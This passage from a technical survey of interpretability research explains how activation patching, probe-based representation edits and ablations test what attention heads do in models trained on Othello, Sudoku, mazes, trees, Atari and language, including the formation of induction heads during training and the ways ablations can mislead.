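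The cut caused a drop of more than 1.5 in a tenth of the filtered puzzles, which is about 2,250 positions, or 0.25% of the original 900,000. Nobody has reported how often the cut matters in the rest. The control cuts produced no comparable group of strongly affected puzzles, so the result shows that Leela sometimes depends on a link between the squares of two of its own moves. It doesn't show how much of Leela's playing strength comes from such links. Jenner pointed out that much of that strength comes from choosing well in ordinary positions.

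A puzzle where cutting the entry has no effect is also hard to interpret. Leela may have chosen the move without using the third move, or L13H3 may have carried the same information. A second winning line can also hide an effect. Jenner described to Filan an informal test on a few positions where either of two first moves led to checkmate. Interfering with one of them left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined.

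## Patching heads and editing board states found by probes

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find the head they ablated in Leela. Patching can also show what information a head passes on, which ablation can't. Other researchers have combined patching with probes. They use the probes to find where a model represents a board or a maze, then change that representation and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

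### Activation patching step by step

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, used a version with four steps:

1. Choose an input s with the right answer r, and a similar input s′ with a different right answer r′.
2. Run the model on s and save the activation of interest, such as one head's output.
3. Run the model on s′, overwrite that activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the network run as usual.
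4. Measure logit(r) − logit(r′) and compare it with the same difference in an ordinary run on s′.

Suppose a head in a maze solver outputs which of two corridors is open. Removing the head should make the model worse, but so could removing a head that outputs the same vector in every maze. Patching distinguishes the two heads. Copying the first head's output from a maze where the left corridor is open into one where the right corridor is open should make the model go left. Copying the second head's output changes nothing, because it is the same in both mazes.

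For the same reason, patching misses any information that the two inputs share, and the result depends on how the experimenter pairs them. It also doesn't separate a head's attention pattern from its value vectors. Suppose a head attends to two positions:

| Source of the weights | Source of the values | Weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s′ | s′ | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, −1 | −0.6 |
| s | s | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.9 |
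| s | s′ | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, −1 | 0.8 |
| s′ | s | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.2 |

Copying the whole output changes it from −0.6 to 0.9. The attention pattern alone produces most of that change, but an experimenter who copies only the whole output can't tell. The head experiments below all replaced, removed or steered whole outputs.

Experiments on board states can support two separate claims. The first is that the model uses a board state that a probe can read. The second is that a particular attention pattern builds that board state. Editing the residual stream tests only the first claim, because the edit overwrites whatever the heads have written. To test the second, an experimenter has to change the head or its pattern and then check whether the board state changes.

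### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues edited one tile at a time. They took the residual stream x at the latest move and repeatedly adjusted it to make the probe p read the desired board B′:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here α is the step size and L is the probe's error. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most likely moves, and counted the illegal moves in the model's list and the legal moves missing from it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* replaced the gradient steps with a single addition, x + αw, where w is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

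| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a tile's colour, gradient steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a tile's colour, one addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the direction for "just flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The unreachable boards are the most convincing case because no sequence of moves in training could have led to them. The model therefore can't be relying on what usually follows a similar game, and must be computing the legal moves from its representation of the board.

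The edits don't show that the model always finds its moves this way. Late in the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Fewer squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. The edits still work at that stage, which suggests the model has more than one way to find the same moves.

Both groups had to edit several layers. In one example from Li and colleagues, a tile edited at the fifth layer returned to its real colour at the sixth, and the edit lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. They edited only the latest position, so the likely explanation is that attention heads in later layers could still fetch the real board from earlier positions. The reversal is indirect evidence that heads carry board information, but it doesn't identify the heads or show that they need their alternating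 patterns.

The evidence is more direct for empty squares. A probe for whether a square is empty was right 76.8% of the time just before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it. The vectors that first-layer heads write for a played move also point roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86). First-layer attention therefore supplies the information about which squares are empty. It may not need a selective pattern to do so, because a head that attended equally to all earlier moves would also pass on which squares players had used.

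Researchers have also looked for the Othello board without probes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that a linear mapping could align their representations closely. Like probing, this method doesn't change anything inside the models, so it can't show that they use what they represent.

### Moving a digit into a row, column and box

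Kniazev and Fijalkow found that their Sudoku model doesn't represent the board mainly cell by cell. Probes for the digit in each cell were right at most 80% of the time. In the middle layers, probes perfectly identified whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box, and which digits were still possible in each cell.

The probe directions for possible digits suggest that the model represents whether a digit is possible in a cell as an equal sum of three perpendicular directions, one each for the cell's row, column and box. A digit is possible in an empty cell if it is missing from all three. Under this representation, the probe directions for two cells would have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one of these regions and 2/3 if they share two. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none.

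To test whether the model uses the row, column and box directions, they took 300 positions in which the model was about to place a digit d in a cell. They saved the residual stream x₁ before the placement and x₂ after it, then copied three components from the second into the first:

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ_S (w_S·x₂ − w_S·x₁) w_S

The sum runs over the cell's row, column and box, and w_S is the unit-length probe direction for "d is present in S". The edited state therefore represents d as already present in all three regions, which makes the planned placement illegal. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

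That figure is less informative than it looks, because edits at the three earliest depths changed the top prediction at least 95% of the time, even though the stable representation appears only at layer 4. A large enough edit may change the top prediction at any depth. The drop in the placement's logit distinguishes the layers better. The logit is normally 16.8, and it fell by 9 to 15 at the three earliest depths and by up to 25 in the middle of the network.

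After edits in the middle layers, about three quarters of the new top predictions were legal on the original board, so the edits didn't simply destroy the model's ability to play. But the share was already about 70% for the earliest edits, so the result isn't specific to the middle layers. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to these rows, columns and boxes. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that their causal evidence for the directions comes from a single patching method.

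Their head ablations don't show whether heads with these attention patterns build the board state. Removing a head that concentrates on one region made repeated digits in that region more plausible in the model's output, but they didn't measure the effect with the row, column and box probes. Two of the three heads are also in layers 5 and 6, after the representation has formed, so they may use the board state without having built it.

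### Pushing the ball and paddle in an Atari simulator

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL*, studied IRIS, which simulates Atari games by turning each frame into 16 tokens and using a transformer to predict the frames that follow. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, linear probes could read the positions of both objects.

Zhang pushed the activations at layer 5 along the probe directions and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

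Zhang's experiment is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits. Pushing activations further in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and Zhang did not compare the results with random directions. The measure also records only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit put it. At the largest push reported, the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball direction. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but pushes of equal length may not represent equal distances on the screen.

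The heads in IRIS that attend to particular parts of the screen can have done little to make the ball's horizontal position readable, because most of that information was already in the tokenizer's output, which the transformer takes as input. A linear probe explained 83% of the variation in the position from the tokenizer's output and 85% from the best transformer layer. The heads may still use the position to predict where the ball goes next.

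### From attention heads to maze connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested the link between heads and a represented state. They trained two six-layer transformers on mazes with exactly one route between any two cells. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, each as four tokens: a cell, a connector, the other cell and a semicolon. It then gives the start and target, and the model writes the route cell by cell. The model with eight heads per layer solved 96.6% of mazes, and the one with four solved 94.3%.

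Three of the eight first-layer heads in one model and all four in the other gather connections at the semicolons. From each semicolon, they attend one or three tokens back, to the two cells that the connection joins. In the eight-head model, one head attends more to cells that would be black on a chessboard, and another attends more to the white ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so together these heads can attend to both ends of every connection.

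The heads in the eight-head model gather the connection just before the semicolon only for about the first 100 tokens of an input. After that, they attend five and seven tokens back, to the two cells of the connection before that one.

Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find out what information the models store at the semicolons. This is a form of dictionary learning, which He and colleagues had used on Othello. The four-head model had a separate feature for each connection, while the eight-head model used both a general semicolon feature and a feature for the specific connection.

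They then replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection. The features for that connection changed, and each head mainly affected the parts of the maze that its weights favoured. This is good evidence that the heads help build these features. However, Spies and colleagues scaled each head's effects to that head's own maximum, so the results show where a head contributes but not which head contributes most. They also replaced whole outputs, so they did not test the role of the attention patterns.

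The last step was to edit the features and see whether the route changed. Adding a connection meant setting its feature to the highest value observed in a small sample of mazes, and removing one meant setting its feature to zero. Each connection was tested on 200 mazes, and an edit counted as successful if the model behaved as though the maze had changed accordingly. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In the eight-head model, adding worked 35% of the time and removing never worked.

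The second result gives little evidence about how that model uses connections, because the mazes in the removal test had more connections than the model had seen in training, and it couldn't solve inputs of that length even without an edit. Adding connections through their features sometimes worked where listing them in the input would have made the model fail, so its trouble with longer mazes comes at least partly from input length.

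Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But the two edits also differ in size, because switching a feature on changed every semicolon in the input, while switching it off usually changed only the one where it was active. Later layers may also recover a removed connection from the two cells' tokens, which the edit left in place.

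### Why earlier maze edits failed

In an earlier project, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers could decode the maze from the model's internal representation but struggled to change the model's behaviour by editing that representation. In the best models, linear probes on the single token that marks the start of the route identified over 90% of the walls correctly. The researchers also found an "adjacency head" that attends to cells one open step away from the current one.

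These results don't establish a link between the adjacency head and the maze representation, because the head was in a small model in which probes found no clear maze. Probes could decode the maze from a larger model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left ablations of the heads to future work.

Spies and colleagues report the failed edits and explain them by the two-part code in models like their eight-head one. Suppose a semicolon's vector is g + c, where g marks any semicolon and c marks a particular connection. A probe for the connection may learn a direction that mixes the two. Such a direction can be accurate for reading the connection but wrong for changing it, because adding g + c to another semicolon, which already contains g, produces 2g, and later layers may never have received that amount in training. Adding c alone avoids the doubling.

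Where the edit was made may also matter. The published probes read the maze at the token that starts the route. If the earlier edits changed only that token, the semicolons would still have held the original connections, and later heads could have fetched them again, much as Othello-GPT's heads can fetch the real board from earlier moves.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

A path-finding task shows in more detail what a head writes. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and one head per layer on trees with 16 nodes, in which each node leads to at most two others. The input lists the tree's 15 links, then the goal, then the root, where the path starts. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

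It is easier to find the path by working backwards from the goal, because every node except the root has only one parent, while a node may lead to two others, only one of which leads to the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies models that can write out the backward path first and then reverse it. Brinkmann and colleagues' model cannot write out the backward path, so it must trace it internally before it writes its first step.

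Suppose the path is 4 → 9 → 2 → 7, the model is at 4, and the goal is 7. The layers work as follows:

1. The first head copies each link's parent node to the position of its child node, and copies the goal, 7, to the final position.
2. The second head finds the link that ends in 7 and copies its parent, 2.
3. The third head finds the link that ends in 2 and copies 9.
4. The fourth head finds the link that ends in 9 and copies 4. This is the current node, so the next step must be 9.

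The paper calls the heads that do this "deduction heads". Each of the five layers after the first can climb one link. Probe results support the first step. After layer 1, probes could read the full link at the child's position with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer.

To test what the heads write, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing. Ordinary patching copies an activation between inputs that differ in some fact, and the answer should change. Causal scrubbing copies an activation between inputs on which it should mean the same thing according to the hypothesis, and the answer should stay the same. Here the hypothesis was that the head in layer l writes the node l − 1 links above the goal. They therefore swapped each head's output between trees that shared that node but could differ elsewhere. The score is

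share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the loss and L_random comes from a model that gives every token the same probability. For paths of up to five links, the score was close to 100%.

This means little unless the score is high. With 35 possible tokens, L_random is ln 35, or about 3.56. A model that had narrowed the answer to two nodes and was guessing between them would have a loss of 0.69, and would still score about 81% if the intact model's loss were near zero. A score close to 100% rules out that much missing information.

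A head that the model does not use would also pass the test, because swapping its output would change nothing. Causal scrubbing therefore works best alongside swaps between trees that do not share the node, which should make the answer worse if the model uses the head. This model has only one head per layer, and some of these heads must matter because only heads can bring information about the tree to the final position.

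The deduction heads also give unusually good reason to think the attention pattern matters. They put nearly all their weight on one position, so their output is close to a single value vector determined by the pattern. Flattening the pattern would blend information from the whole input, including all 15 links. This is an inference, since the scrubbing test replaced the heads' outputs without changing their patterns. The inference also covers only inputs that listed the links from the leaves up to the root, although the training inputs listed them in random order.

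### Stored subpaths and a gap in the attention

This method alone can't cover paths of more than five links. The model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces of path at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. The final position can then combine these pieces with its own. A probe read the stored pieces with an F1 score of 93%.

Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions, after layer 4, with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, very little at five, and a substantial effect beyond that. This dependence on distance is good evidence for the proposed role, because a swap that merely disrupted the network should have harmed short paths too. The blocking experiment described earlier provides the remaining evidence, since it used masks to find which of these positions the final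 position needs to attend to.

On long paths, "deduction head" doesn't fully describe the last two heads. When Brinkmann and colleagues made the same-node swap in them, the model confidently gave wrong answers. The researchers concluded from the heads' weights and an example that these heads attend to every link except those leaving the current node. Each link they attend to lowers the logit of its child and raises that of its parent.

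For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. A leaf has no outgoing links, so its logit falls. The heads skip the links that lead to the current node's children, so the logits of these children aren't reduced, and they rise for those that have children of their own. The model therefore favours next steps that don't lead straight to a dead end.

This pattern would look almost uniform in a picture, but the gap is the important part. Suppose the current node has two children and the head spreads its weight equally over the other 13 links. Flattening the pattern over all 15 would reduce each weight only from 1/13 to 1/15, but it would remove the advantage the gap gives the children. Small deviations from an even pattern can therefore carry a signal. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with probes but did not test the gap by changing the pattern.

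### Choosing between two versions of Othello

The Othello experiment that comes closest to testing the link varies the rules of the game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a transformer on ordinary Othello and on a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line, so the same moves can lead to different boards. Editing the board state worked in both games, and directions from a probe trained on one game were nearly as effective in the other.

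A separate probe identified which game the model was playing. To find which components build this information, Chawla and colleagues zeroed each component's output at the latest move, one component at a time, and measured the probe's margin, which is its logit for the right game minus its logit for the wrong one.

| Component zeroed | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| MLP in layer 4 | −3.97 |
| All attention in layer 5 | −1.58 |
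| Head 5 in layer 5 | −1.77 |
| Next most important head in layer 5 | −0.17 |

Head 5 therefore helps supply the information that the probe reads. Zeroing it alone did slightly more damage than zeroing the whole attention layer, so the other heads together seem to counteract it slightly. The MLP probably provides the information that the head passes on, since its output was large on tiles where the two games imply different boards and close to zero on the others.

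They then tested whether the model acts on this information, using openings that are legal in both games. Among moves legal in only one of the games, the model gave 48% of the probability to those legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the layer-4 MLP, head 5 and the layer-5 MLP towards ordinary Othello raised this to 68%, and pushing them towards the other game lowered it to 1%. Pushing head 5 alone had a weaker effect. Pushing the next most important head along a direction learned for it in the same way had no effect. This direction is a better control than a random one because it comes from a comparable head in the same layer.

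The experiment links a head to the model's representation of which game is in progress, rather than of the board state, and links that representation to the model's moves.

Removing all three components lowered the total probability of legal moves, the usual measure of Othello performance, only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so the effect would have been easy to miss with that measure alone. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

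## Induction heads during training

Most of the experiments so far changed a model after training. Researchers have followed induction heads as models train more closely than any other attention pattern, so these heads are the best case for seeing what evidence gathered during training can add.

### How a model continues A B C A

In the sequence A B C A, an induction head should attend from the last A to B, the token that followed A last time, and make B more likely to come next. It has to pick out position 2 because of what stands at position 1. One head can't do this alone, because its score for a source depends only on what the source and receiving positions themselves contain. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information:

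| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "A came before" |
| 3 | C | "B came before" |
| 4 | A | "C came before" |

The induction head's query at position 4 encodes the current token, A, and its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote. The query matches only the key at position 2. If the score is 4 there and 0 at the other three positions, position 2 gets 95% of the attention weight. The value vector at position 2 encodes B, and the head's output raises B's logit.

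Olsson and colleagues found signs of a different route in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the last A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the next position. Both routes produce the same attention pattern.

Tracing either route is hard in a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it shows this pattern and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

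### A jump early in training

In-context learning means using information in the input to make better predictions, without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

In models with at least two layers, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short window early in training. A gap of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never developed much of a gap.

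The models' mistakes also changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared before. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in prediction wouldn't explain why they became worse at "Mrs Potter".

All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine heads across layers for the first time during this window. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

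They therefore changed the architecture. Their "smeared keys" mix each position's key with the one before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A single layer can now form induction heads, because the key at B also contains information about A. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The intervention affects more than induction heads, because smeared keys help any head that selects a source token by what came before it.

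The ablations give more direct evidence. Removing heads one at a time from small attention-only models showed that induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. These ablations were pattern-preserving, so they did not measure any effect a head had through attention patterns in later layers.

| Evidence | Type | Models |
|---|---|---|
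| Induction heads and the gain appear together | Correlation | Up to 13 billion parameters |
| Smeared keys move both | Intervention on the architecture | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads lowers the gain | Intervention on the heads | Up to six layers |

For large models, the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning therefore rests on correlation, analogy with small models and a few examples. One example is an induction head in the largest model, which nobody removed to test its effect. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, such as a month followed by an animal, even when the words differed.

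A higher in-context learning score doesn't always mean a better model. Removing most other heads raised the score, and Olsson and colleagues think this happened because the damaged models had more left to gain from context.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on the learning process in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Their models saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the models had to read them from the input.

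The models had two attention layers with eight heads each. At first they learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

To find out why the change was so abrupt, Singh and colleagues fixed part of the computation at its ideal form from the start of training and let the rest learn, a method called "clamping". They kept only one second-layer head, Head 3, which normally became the strongest.

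| Part they fixed | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The pattern of one previous-token head | A similar jump |
| Everything the first layer supplies | A sharper jump, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | A nearly smooth improvement |
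| The induction head's pattern | A smooth improvement with no jump |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing on the previous item, matching the current item to it, and copying the label. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the clamp in the third row also kept the current and previous items separate, which made matching easier. This may partly explain the sharper jump in that row.

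A small calculation shows why parts that depend on each other can produce a plateau. Let numbers a, b and c stand for the quality of the three parts, and suppose that training minimises ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then improves a at a rate of

bc(1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. It rises to about 0.1 if c is fixed at 1, and to 0.9 if b and c are both fixed at 1. Each part learns slowly while the others are poor, and then they all speed up together. Singh and colleagues analysed a version of this model in which a, b and c are vectors.

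Clamping could also explain why harder data delayed the jump. Using more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and using more labels did the reverse. In the full model, both changes had the same visible effect, a later jump.

Clamping a pattern throughout training can give a different result from intervening on saved checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers store during training. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one a perfect induction pattern only during testing. The loss still changed abruptly across the checkpoints, although it had fallen smoothly when they fixed the same pattern throughout training. In the ordinary run, the copying part had received little useful information before the abrupt change, so it had learned too little for a perfect pattern at test time to help enough. Interventions on a series of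 checkpoints give causal evidence about the model at each one, but only correlational evidence about what drove the learning.

### Heads that can replace each other

All eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing Head 3 from the trained model reduced accuracy to about 98%, while removing any other single head had almost no effect. Head 3 alone also reached about 98%, so either Head 3 or the other seven together were nearly enough.

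The remaining heads work in parallel with Head 3, and no layer comes after them, so they didn't adjust to make up for its loss. Their unchanged outputs still added up to the right answer in most cases. They also don't seem to specialise in Head 3's mistakes. Head 5 alone was right 65% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time on the sequences Head 3 alone got wrong.

Singh and colleagues also separated the heads' attention patterns from the content they carry. On its own, head 3 made 1,553 errors on 78,400 sequences, but only 58 when they gave it a perfect attention pattern, so nearly all its errors came from attending to the wrong place. Head 7 on its own was right only 70.7% of the time even with a perfect pattern, because it didn't copy labels reliably.

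In the first layer, three heads attended to the previous item. Singh and colleagues removed either these three or the other five, while giving the second layer either the attention patterns or the value vectors from an intact run:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns kept | Accuracy with values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

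The previous-token heads therefore matter almost entirely because they direct the second layer's attention, while the other five matter for the content that layer copies. When Singh and colleagues removed all eight and kept the values, accuracy fell to 11%, which is worse than guessing among the five labels. The second-layer heads still had the right content but attended to the wrong places, so this model needs their attention patterns.

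### Do induction heads carry in-context learning?

In the character task, the answer always appears in the input. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) notes that most work on induction heads uses copying tasks like this one, and argues that these heads alone can't explain how models infer a task from examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite word". To find function vector heads, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

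The comparison covered 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. The scores were still related, since function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring induction heads and function vector heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on prompts with ten examples. Removing function vector heads did the most damage, but removing induction heads also did more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test without removing any head in the top 2% of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did a lot.

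The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the dispute is therefore about two abilities that share a name. Induction heads help a model use a long text to predict its next token, but few-shot accuracy (performance on a task shown through a few examples) seems to depend more on function vector heads.

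However, Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their measured effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and induction heads only for their attention patterns, so it is unsurprising that the function vector heads mattered more for few-shot answers. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Leaving the top function vector heads in place also spares the induction heads with the largest known effects from ablation. The experiment shows that an induction pattern is a poor guide to which heads few-shot accuracy depends on, but it is weaker evidence that heads with this pattern contribute nothing.

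Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads during training. They added short passages containing a sequence of 20 random tokens and its copy, using more of these passages at the start of training than at the end, and kept the total computation the same. They trained other models on passages with the second copy reversed, or on a mixture of both kinds. In the two smaller model sizes, the extra copying generally made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but few-shot performance didn't reliably improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest induction heads and did best on simple function-like tasks.

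Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Accuracy on the function-like tasks fell most in the models trained only on natural text, so they concluded that these models rely more heavily on a few induction heads. This conclusion is less clear after subtracting the effect of removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points of the intact model's score.

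| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward copies | Reversed copies | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 39.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 10.4 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 billion | 15.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 4.7 |

At the middle size, two of the models trained with copying depended more on their induction heads than the natural-text model did. The control was also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its score by 17%. The evidence is weaker for the claim about which models rely on the pattern most than for the claim that strengthening it needn't improve performance.

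### Changing the pattern at successive checkpoints

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, changed attention patterns at many points in training, although the heads they studied don't perform induction. These heads attend from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" or "friendly". Rivière and Trott measured how well differences between a model's vectors for such ambiguous words explained human ratings of how related the meanings were.

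In a language model with 14 million parameters, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended to the helpful word as the model improved. At each checkpoint, Rivière and Trott set these heads' query and key matrices to zero. Apart from the effect of any bias terms, this makes all the attention scores equal, which flattens the attention pattern without changing the value matrices. In a second version, they instead reset the query and key matrices to their values after the first training step. As controls, they did the same to two other heads in the same layer.

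Averaged over training, zeroing the two heads removed 21 percentage points more of the intact model's performance than the controls did, and resetting them removed 33 more. The difference appeared at around step 1,000, about when performance first rose sharply. One head mattered more early in training and the other more later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Testing only the finished model would have understated the importance of the head that mattered earlier.

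The controls show that flattening just any head in that layer does not do the same damage. They are weaker evidence that attention to the helpful word is what matters, because the control heads paid that word little attention and may already have had diffuse patterns, which flattening would change less. The label "disambiguation head" also fits one of the heads poorly. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", that head, the one that mattered later, attended mainly to "of", so it was mostly attending to the previous word. The other head still attended to "friendly".

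In a model with 410 million parameters, Rivière and Trott altered six heads and paired each with a control head from the same layer. Altering the six heads did only slightly more damage than altering the controls, and the difference disappeared in the last layer, where the model's vectors matched human ratings best. Other heads or later layers may have supplied the same information.

### Training without a pattern and removing it afterwards

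A network trained without an attention pattern can find another solution, as Zhong and colleagues' equal-attention models did, but a network that loses the pattern after training has no such chance. When Singh and colleagues left Head 2 as the only active second-layer head in a trained model, accuracy was 75%. When they trained the same network with only that head active from the start, it became nearly perfect, though it learned more slowly.

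A network can even adapt to a wrong attention pattern during training. Singh and colleagues forced one head to attend only to the wrong label throughout training and left the other heads free. The network still learned quickly, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Imposing the same pattern on an induction head after ordinary training would presumably promote the wrong answer, because the rest of the network would have learned to treat the label that head copies as the answer.

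Aoyama and Wilcox, who had found that removing single heads couldn't explain why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after the jump, also trained two-layer models with a penalty on the induction pattern:

L = L_prediction + λ Σ A_ij

The sum covers the attention entries that an induction head would use on repeated random sequences, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The induction pattern almost disappeared and in-context learning fell, so these models did not find a full replacement. The penalty had a mixed effect on how well the models fit reading times, while penalising a different pattern, which links grammatically related words, generally improved the fit. A penalty during training can change everything the model learns afterwards, so its effect may differ from that of removing a head after training.

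A model could also need an attention pattern while it is learning but not after training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began as induction heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000, and no function vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism may help models learn the more complex one. Removing induction heads from a finished model can't test this, because any such help would have come during training. A better test would suppress induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still form.

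## Why an ablation can mislead, and the controls that help

Removing the strongest induction head from Singh and colleagues' model lowered its accuracy only to about 98%, because the other seven heads in the layer could do the task almost as well without it. An experimenter who tested only that head might have concluded that it hardly mattered. It is also easy to overestimate a head's importance, because removing it can do damage that has little to do with the task. A small programming error can also mean that the experimenter never removed the head.

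### Two heads that hide each other's effects

Suppose two heads affect the score that a model gives the right move. They could interact in at least three ways:

- **Parallel:** Both heads write 1, and a later MLP caps the total at 1.
- **Backup:** Head 1 writes 1, and head 2 writes 1 only when head 1 writes nothing.
- **Opposition:** Head 1 writes 1, and head 2 writes −0.7 times whatever head 1 wrote.

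The table gives the move's score after each ablation.

| Arrangement | Intact | Without head 1 | Without head 2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposition | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both the parallel and backup arrangements, removing either head alone doesn't lower the score, but removing both takes it to zero. The scores are the same for both arrangements, so the experimenter has to compare head 2's output before and after removing head 1. The output stays at 1 if the heads are parallel and rises from 0 to 1 if head 2 is a backup.

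In the opposition case, head 1 adds 1 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. That figure is correct as the net effect of removing the head. In the backup case, the intact model's whole score comes from head 1, but removing it leaves the score unchanged, so the ablation measures its importance as zero.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) contains an example of this ambiguity. In the first layer of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, heads 0 and 2 both concentrate their attention on a few positions. Removing head 2 has a large effect, but removing head 0 has almost none. Head 0 may do nothing useful, or head 2 may make up for its loss. If removing both did more damage than removing head 2 alone, that would support the second explanation.

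### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

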